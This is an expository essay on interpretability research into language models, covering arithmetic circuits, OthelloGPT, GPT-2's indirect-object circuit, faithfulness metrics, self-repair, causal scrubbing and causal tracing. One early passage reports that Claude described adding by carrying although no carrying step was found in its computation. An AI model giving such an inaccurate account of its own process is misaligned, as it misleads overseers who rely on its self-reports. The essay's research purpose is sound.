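In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They trained a second network to rewrite the outputs of the model's MLP blocks as combinations of features, then tracked how the features influenced one another.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model it studied computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. In one path, which estimates the size of the answer, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles the last digits. It includes a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, activating when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this path promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two paths lead to 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

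The researchers suppressed features to test this. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The program synthesis specialist's view predicts this kind of result, in which the parts are mostly separate but don't always behave as their labels suggest. These tests concern particular sums, so they don't show how much of the model's addition is explained overall. Across ordinary text, the second network reproduced the MLP outputs with an average error of about 22 per cent.

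The model also reuses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, the entry helps the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Programmers would recognise this as a subroutine, even though it works by looking up a memorised fact.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no carrying step in the model's computation. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

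A network needs intermediate steps like these for a mathematical reason. A standard neuron only adds up its inputs before applying its nonlinear function, so if a and b reach it separately, its total has the form g(a) + h(b). The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore add up to the same number as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. This means a neuron that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for at least one of the others, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. Some of what looks like a preference for crude rules may come from the architecture.

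### How far the three accounts conflict

The accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. A wave that repeats every 10 and peaks at 5 is highest at 5, 15, 25 and so on, so a neuron that fires only when the wave is above 0.95 of its maximum detects numbers that end in 5. With the same threshold, a neuron that follows a wave that repeats every 100 and peaks at 92 detects numbers from 87 to 97. Researchers could correctly describe these neurons either as trigonometric or as heuristics for last digits and ranges.

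The helix can't describe everything, however. Some features in Claude respond to numbers that start with particular digits, which simple waves don't capture. Nikankin and colleagues also regard waves as only part of a larger mechanism.

Work from 2026 supports the view that language models learn a mixture of algorithms and rules of thumb. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that use waves to compute the sum of two numbers, and finds that the model also uses ordinary addition for cyclic concepts. But the researchers had to make their intervention on these waves ten times stronger to steer the model's answers, which suggests that later layers also rely on something else. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) traces part of the variation in what models learn to how they split numbers into tokens. If the answer takes several tokens of three digits each, the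 model has to add modulo 1,000, and networks trained on this develop circular representations. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which one a network learns depends partly on chance.

### OthelloGPT

A similar dispute concerns OthelloGPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. They trained classifiers that could predict the state of each square from the network's activations. They then altered the activations to represent a different board position, and the predicted moves changed to ones that were legal in that position. The network seemed to keep track of the board much as a hand-written program would.

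In 2024, a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined how the network works out the state of the board. They found many separate rules, each covering a small area. For example, a rule might identify which discs must have flipped if a certain square has just been played and its neighbours are occupied. They couldn't rule out that the network also uses a compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't. Nikankin and colleagues find heuristics less surprising here than in arithmetic, because such rules can cover a board game, but no single heuristic is likely to work for every sum.

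Both findings about OthelloGPT can be true. The model represents the squares of the board as variables that researchers can read and change, which fits one assumption behind the program metaphor. But it may compute those variables using a long list of special cases, which would count against another assumption, that there is a description of the model much shorter than its weights.

### What the word "algorithm" rules out

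A bag of heuristics is itself an algorithm that checks every rule, adds points to the answers each rule favours, and gives the answer with the most points. Every network implements an algorithm in this broad sense, since multiplying by the weights layer by layer is one, so the term doesn't distinguish one network from another. People who contrast algorithms with heuristics usually use "algorithm" more narrowly, to mean a procedure that has a short description and keeps working on inputs far from the training data.

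The more regular a set of rules is, the shorter its description can be. Ten rules for the last digit and twenty for the range (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on) are enough to identify every sum of two numbers below 100. Two lines of code can generate all thirty, so a network with exactly these rules would have a short algorithm written out case by case. If the ranges have irregular gaps and some rules fail to fire when they should, an accurate description has to list the exceptions. Nikankin and colleagues found rules that did not fire on some of the problems they should have covered, so the language models' rules are at least partly irregular.

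Describing Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix for a sum takes about 37,000 numbers, because each of its nine components needs a direction in GPT-J's residual stream, which takes 4,096 numbers. Their formula for a single neuron has 27 adjustable numbers, or about 124,000 for the 4,587 neurons they studied. These formulas replace about 19 million input weights, which makes the description about 150 times shorter but loses roughly a quarter of the performance. A table of every sum the researchers tested would have only 10,000 entries, though it wouldn't describe the mechanism. Describing how GPT-J adds currently takes far more space than writing out all the answers, which isn't true of the ripple-carry adder. Addition should be one of the easier parts of a large model to describe, and Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress a whole model into an account that a person can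 grasp.

These studies largely leave untested the other half of the narrower meaning, whether a procedure keeps working on unfamiliar inputs, because they used numbers short enough to fit in one token. Research on longer numbers has found something closer to the school method. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. It also describes work by Wen and colleagues, who found that when models add numbers of around ten digits, their wrong answers tend to be off by one. They attribute this to noise that pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. A carrying rule has to include some noise in the carry to predict these errors, but that makes its description hardly any longer.

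## Whether a circuit is a separable part with its own job

Nikankin and colleagues began their study of arithmetic by identifying a few attention heads and MLP blocks that accounted for most of Llama 3's performance on the task. Much research on language models begins the same way: researchers look for the part of a network that produces some behaviour, then try to explain how that part works. This makes sense only if the network has such a part. Researchers have probably tested this assumption most often on a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

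### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues text such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They filled 15 templates for sentences like this with random names, places and objects, and compared the model's scores for the two names. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, and the model gave the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time.

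A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, cross out any name that appears twice, and give the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. Path patching changes only what a head sends along a chosen route, whereas ordinary activation patching changes what it sends to every later component. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no single answer was right.

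The researchers first patched the direct route from each head to the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of these mostly attended to "Mary" and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these heads "name movers".

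The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They patched the routes into the name movers and identified four earlier heads. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Using the same method, the researchers then found still earlier heads that detect that "John" has occurred before.

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
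|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detects at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Uses the copied information to detect the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
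| Backup name mover | Raises the score of "Mary" if researchers remove the name movers |

The heads that detect the repetition mostly pass on where "John" first occurred rather than the name itself. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position signal had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in their outputs from sentences with other names in the same positions had less than 8 per cent. Programmers would call this position signal a pointer, a value that records where to find something.

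The explanation leaves out the MLP blocks. GPT-2 could still do the task when the researchers removed any single MLP block other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the blocks after the first. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task by themselves. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP blocks for later work.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other heads with their averages over the three-name sentences. Averaging removes information about which names are in the sentence but keeps what is the same throughout a template, such as the fact that a name should come next. With only the circuit's heads working normally, the difference between the two names' scores was 0.46 lower than in the full model, and the circuit had a faithfulness of 87 per cent.

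A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose a network has two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the performance of both should drop by about the same amount.

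There are about 67 million ways to choose a set from 26 heads, so the researchers could test only some of them. The circuit and the model stayed close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they built a set one head at a time to maximize the gap between the circuit and the model, the gap reached as much as 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score difference of 3.56. The model evidently had other ways to do the task that the circuit didn't include.

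The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary parts, but its standard is low. For every head in the circuit, the researchers found some set of other heads such that, after removing that set, removing the head as well changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original difference.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the full circuit did. By faithfulness alone it would be the better circuit, although it leaves out heads that the model uses. On completeness, it did worse than the full circuit when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them, and the two did about equally badly in the targeted search.

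The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent without it. With a similar sentence about John, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. This is better evidence than the faithfulness score in one respect, because it comes from sentences unlike those used to find the circuit. But Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and they didn't fully understand what the heads were doing in these sentences.

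### How the score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but measured its faithfulness by ablating whole heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement by ablating connections, which matches the description better. The median score rose well above 100 per cent, so the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. The score fell when they ablated at every position in the sentence, or when they replaced activations with those from single three-name sentences instead of averages. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

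A circuit's score depends even on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, while the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80 per cent. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

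The scores also varied widely between sentences. They were higher when the person giving the drink came first. For a few sentences they reached tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model rated the two names almost equally likely, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. A circuit that scores far too high on some sentences and far too low on others can match the model on average without working the same way on any of them.

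Some of this variation comes from ambiguity about the circuit's task. Replacing other heads with averages preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Setting them to zero removes this information, so the circuit would also have to predict that a name comes next.

Miller and colleagues showed the same ambiguity in a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiled program. The program reports what fraction of the letters so far are x. One connection in the network supplies only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Setting it to zero breaks the program, but replacing its contents with those from another input changes nothing. So even with the source code, whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on the kind of ablation.

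### Stricter tests

A score of 87 per cent is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote three statistical tests for an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the network does on an input should have no relation to how well the full model did.
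- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two circuits from compiled programs passed all three. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, and so did another circuit in GPT-2 small that picks a plausible end year for an event such as a war. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The last two circuits come from very small transformers.

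The equivalence test is harsh because it counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that was very slightly worse on every sentence would fail. The independence test can be too lenient, since a circuit passes if the test detects no relation, which can also happen when there is too little data.

Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than at least nine in ten random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's connections, so it isn't an arbitrary selection. But removing about 20 per cent of its connections had little effect on its faithfulness, and for the circuit that picks years the figure was about 50 per cent.

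Shi and colleagues' tests also showed a problem with judging a circuit by how much damage its removal does. When they removed the indirect-object circuit by patching in activations from altered sentences, it did more damage than patching the entire model. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero instead.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues had discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they removed all three at once, expecting GPT-2 to fail. The score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the name movers' job. The researchers added eight of these to the circuit. Four behaved much like name movers even before the removal, while others normally did something different, such as copying both names equally.

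They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so favours networks with spare components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball).

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each layer adds directly to the score for the answer. Ablating the layer should lower the score by at least that much, and by more if later layers depended on its output. For most layers, the score fell by less. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more to the right answer.

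Some late MLP blocks also normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 points to the answer's score. If that layer is removed, a later attention layer might add 1 point more than usual and an MLP block might subtract 1 point less, so the score falls by 1 point instead of 3. In McGrath and colleagues' model, these two responses together offset about 70 per cent of the loss at middle layers.

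Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes also compensate for the loss of single heads on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30 per cent of the compensation needed no backup heads and came from the normalisation step, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before scoring the tokens. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the smaller size amplifies everything that remains, including other evidence for the right answer.

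Because of self-repair, a small drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence that the ablated component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may be more likely to have something that compensates for their loss. Self-repair also makes the boundary of a circuit unclear. The backup heads do little of the name movers' job while the name movers are working, so a description of what GPT-2 normally does could leave out the backup heads, but a description of how it responds to ablation has to include them.

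It is strange that a network compensates for damage it never suffers in use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would reward robustness. Another possibility is that later layers routinely adjust to what earlier ones have written. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer changed the strength of its correction.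 A layer's output is therefore a poor guide to what the rest of the network receives. But the effect was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

### Whether a task's circuit is specific to that task

Even if a circuit is faithful and removing it destroys a behaviour, it might not be specific to that behaviour, because the network might need the same components for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science exam questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

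Patching every component separately for thousands of examples would take too long, so Li and Subramani estimated the effects from gradients, which describe how a small change in an activation would change the model's output. They used two methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching). For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10 per cent of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was every unit that appeared in at least half of those circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

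Consistency was the share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. The specificity test compared how much a task's accuracy fell when its own circuit was set to zero with the average fall when the other five tasks' circuits were removed.

| | Median consistency | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
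| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

A model used mostly the same heads and MLP blocks for every addition problem, but removing them harmed addition barely more than removing the components found for science questions. The neurons in a task's circuit mattered much more to that task than to others, except in the indirect-object task, where removing them didn't affect accuracy. A circuit's neurons also made up only a small part of what the model used on any one example.

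Removing the EAP-IG component circuits reduced accuracy far more than removing random components of the same number and type, but removing the RelP component circuits reduced it only slightly more on average. The results don't seem to come from setting activations to zero. When activations were set to their averages instead, the extra damage for components was still only 1.6 and 6.9 points.

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, they made up about 4 per cent of the components but up to 41 per cent of a circuit, and in the Gemma 2 models they made up more than 90 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits. Removing a whole MLP block is a crude intervention, as Wang and colleagues' experience with GPT-2 also suggests. If a block holds many features in superposition, two tasks could use different parts of it and still seem to share it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against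 the separability of circuits made only of attention heads, such as the one in GPT-2.

But a result from Li and Subramani is harder to explain away. They removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive components eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks, as one would expect of a separate part.

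The two discovery methods also often selected different components for the same task. Li and Subramani measured overlap by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 20 components, the circuits would share seven or eight in the first case and about 14 in the second. The method might therefore be a better guide than the task to which components a published circuit contains.

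A unit smaller than an MLP block but larger than a neuron might be both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features in one Gemma model and found that they behaved much like neurons, but didn't test larger models or multi-step tasks.

### Circuits that change with the wording

Another, simpler explanation for the low consistency of neurons may be that a model doesn't do every example of a task in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that standard methods can't reveal this, because they average over all the examples and always return a single circuit.

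To show the problem, researchers mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit for both in Llama 3.1 8B. Faithfulness here is 1 if the circuit matches the model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
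| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful to each task as the circuit found for that task alone. But it was mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits, with only 2 per cent of its connections absent from both. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Someone who didn't know about the mixture could easily have looked for one algorithm to explain it.

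Rai, Geva and Yao then varied the wording within a task without changing the task, for example by making active sentences passive or adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others, in GPT-2 small and two larger models. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on each other's sentences in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For the indirect-object task, the numbers were 3, 14 and 4.

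The 86 one-way cases don't necessarily mean that the model uses different mechanisms. A circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers failed on three, as one would expect if adding three numbers requires everything that adding two does and more. Rai and colleagues also counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be small, though others are large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's finding that models combine several methods to look up items in a list.

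As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group the examples according to which connections seem to matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. The method separated all seven pairs in which neither version's circuit had worked on the other. For the remaining pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method can't yet settle the less obvious cases.

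### Shared parts as subroutines

Li and Subramani suggest a more favourable interpretation of their results, in which a model has general-purpose parts that it uses for many tasks. This could be one reason it can handle new ones. Programs also reuse parts. A program that sorts names and prices may call the same sorting routine for both, and deleting the routine would break both features. Low specificity is therefore compatible with the program metaphor, and with the idea that each part has its own job, as long as the job isn't a whole task.

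There is some evidence that circuits contain subroutines that models reuse across tasks. In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that the circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Medium shared 78 per cent of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are another example. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it. In the indirect-object task, these heads attend to the same position, but GPT-2 uses the result to locate the repeated name.

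Overlap alone is weak evidence that circuits share a subroutine. Li and Subramani point out that circuits overlap even when the tasks have nothing obvious in common, such as addition and science questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose function Li and Subramani didn't study. One of the three attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, from which we can infer little about what it contributes. The other two attended to the words that mattered for each task, which looks more like a subroutine.

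The evidence would be stronger if a part performed the same operation in each task, so that changing its content changed each answer predictably. The entry for 6 and 9 in Claude's addition table meets this standard. The model uses it both to do addition and to predict years.

If models do work this way, tasks may differ in how they connect the shared parts. Li and Subramani removed whole components, so their experiment can't distinguish two tasks that use the same components but route information between them differently. Rai and colleagues selected connections instead, and their circuits for addition and for boxes worked badly on each other's tasks, even though 28 per cent of the connections in the mixed circuit belonged to both. But the two studies used different models and mostly different tasks, and Rai and colleagues tested what a circuit can do alone rather than what its removal destroys.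 A more direct test would be to remove one task's connections, leave its components in place, and check the other tasks.

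## Explanations that failed causal tests

Researchers can find the right components and still be wrong about what those components compute, and a faithfulness score can't detect this mistake. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method for testing explanations of what components compute.

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

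Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* relies on the fact that any explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter. If a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for 5 should work just as well when the input is 8. Researchers write the explanation as a small graph of steps like this one and match each step to a part of the network. A program then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter, and measures how much worse the network performs.

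Suppose a network takes three numbers, adds the first two, and answers yes if the sum is greater than 6 and no otherwise. Researchers wrongly think that one part checks whether the first number is greater than 3, that another part does the same for the second number, and that the network answers yes if either check succeeds. Their explanation still correctly predicts yes for (5, 6, 7), yes for (8, 0, 4) and no for (1, 2, 9).

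Swapping activations reveals the error in the explanation. When the network runs on (8, 0, 4), the explanation allows the researchers to replace the first part's activation with the one from (5, 6, 7), because 8 and 5 are both greater than 3. The network then adds 5 and 0 and wrongly outputs "no". Swapping the third number doesn't change the output, so the researchers were right that the network ignores it.

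The full method makes all the permitted swaps at once, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. It also replaces the activations of supposedly unimportant parts with those from random inputs. Redwood Research preferred these to zeros or averages because a network can depend on a part's usual range of activations even if the part carries no relevant information, which is the claim being tested.

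### A network that checks brackets

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether the brackets in a string are balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and never closes a bracket that isn't open. The researchers had already studied this network by hand and thought two attention heads compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets while a third checked their order.

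The causal test scored explanations on a scale where 100 per cent is the loss of the normal network and 0 per cent is its loss when the right answers are shuffled. The basic explanation scored 88 per cent. The score rose to 93 per cent when the explanation added that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. The 88 per cent score gave little sign that anything was missing, because the method can't easily distinguish two properties that usually occur together in the data.

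The score fell to 72 per cent when the researchers also specified how all three heads get their information. With the swaps that this full explanation allowed, the network's loss was 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have done better, with a loss of about 0.57, because about 26 per cent of the strings were balanced. Loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the explanation may still be mostly right, but it clearly left out something that the network's performance depends on.

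### Induction heads

The usual explanation of induction heads, the best-known circuit in language models, did worse. If a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head helps predict "ley" when "Durs" appears later. According to the usual explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then finds the token marked "urs", which is "ley", and copies it.

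An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it could attend to. It attends most to the token whose key best matches the query, and copies that token's value. In the standard explanation, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the token before the one to be copied, and the value only on the token to be copied.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests of three claims about induction heads, one each about their values, keys and queries, in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. Testing the claim about values alone recovered 90 per cent of performance, where 0 per cent is the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated text. The figure was 79 per cent for keys and 51 per cent for queries. Testing all three claims together recovered only 35 per cent, so the researchers revised the explanation in stages.

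| Explanation | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads, when forming queries, as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

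The last version scored lower than the one before, but the researchers preferred it because its claims were more specific. An explanation with no claims would allow no swaps and would therefore score 100 per cent.

The problem was with this particular hypothesis, since a longer one of the same kind did much better. The longer version still describes a lookup, but one that matches several tokens and uses many heads. The program metaphor also hadn't led everyone to believe the short version was complete. When Redwood's researchers asked some of the people who had proposed the short version to guess its score, they guessed roughly right.

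Saanum (2025) found that five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, use the preceding context to choose between continuations of the same token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates heads that copy single tokens from heads that seem to carry whole words, so the name "induction head" covers more than one operation.

### What the percentages mean

A few months after the group published the method, Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, said he was confused about what the scores meant. A score of 95 per cent would suggest that an explanation was basically correct. A much lower score might come from a good explanation with small omissions, or from an explanation too incomplete to be useful.

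High scores can also be misleading. GPT-2's indirect-object circuit contains heads that make the correct name less likely. Testing an explanation that treats these heads as unimportant weakens their effect, which can compensate for other omissions in the explanation. The method can also be too strict, since it swaps activations only between inputs that the explanation treats as exactly equal, even if the network represents a quantity that varies continuously.

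Shlegeris later wrote that the group stopped doing interpretability research partly because of these results. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and thinks researchers should judge their methods by how well they work on practical tasks. However, one researcher applied causal scrubbing to the modular addition networks and found that the explanation of those networks held up quite well. Some explanations can therefore do well on the test, so the low scores for induction heads probably reflect a gap in the explanation.

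### List positions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried to write code for part of a much larger model, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. Giving the right letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 32 per cent right when scored on the text of the options, but only 26 per cent, about chance, when scored on the letters. The full model got 68 per cent when scored on the letters.

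The researchers identified 32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks that directly raise the right letter's score. Patching in the activations of all 45 from another question usually made the model give that question's answer. The researchers then focused on a group of heads that attend to the right label and copy it. They compressed the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list. In their code, the head compares each label's place with the place of the right answer and copies the label that matches.

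If this is right, it shouldn't matter what the labels are. Neither changing the punctuation between the options nor removing the introduction to the question made a significant difference. But when the researchers used random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although this is weaker evidence because Chinchilla did badly on those questions.

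The vectors for the second label pointed in similar directions whatever the label was, but they were shorter for random letters and shorter still for numbers. The hypothesis was therefore partly wrong. The program metaphor made the error harder to correct, because a variable in a program either holds the number 2 or doesn't, while these vectors represent "second" more strongly for B than for a random letter. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that code may be good enough for a rough account of a circuit, but that a detailed account probably has to keep the linear algebra.

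Some of the other heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right, and most of the MLP blocks mainly help with one or two letters. Chinchilla's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions therefore comes partly from components specialized for particular letters.

### Simplified versions of a network

Researchers often compress activations to a few dimensions before interpreting them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a network compressed in this way still behaves like the original. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and checked whether they could predict the right closing bracket. The networks seemed to have learned an algorithm that a person might write, in which the first layer computes how deeply nested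 each position is and the second uses this to find the most recent bracket still open.

The researchers then compressed the second layer's queries and keys to only four dimensions. The compressed network made almost the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed version often disagreed with it. The compression seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lose finer differences that the network needed for new patterns.

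A similar gap appeared in larger models trained on Java code. When the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier, compressing a single attention head, which behaved like an induction head, left 75 per cent of the predictions unchanged on Java, but as few as 61 per cent on programming languages the model had not seen. Java code with deeper nesting than in training produced no clear gap, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also help to predict the right bracket.

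This probably happens because this kind of compression keeps the dimensions along which activations vary most, and a feature can vary little but still be important. An experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network. With two dimensions left, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

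The method was at fault in these cases. The bracket network followed its algorithm more reliably than the compressed version did, so the failure is no evidence against the program metaphor. But another of Friedman and colleagues' simplifications made the network look better than it was. They made the second layer attend only to the position it weighted most heavily, as a program would, instead of spreading its attention over several positions. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, this version did slightly better than the original, which got about 75 per cent right, so anyone who treated the network as that program would have overestimated its accuracy on those strings.

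### Where a fact is and where to change it

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a language model stores facts. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and see where the probability recovers most. Meng and colleagues used the average results to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer.

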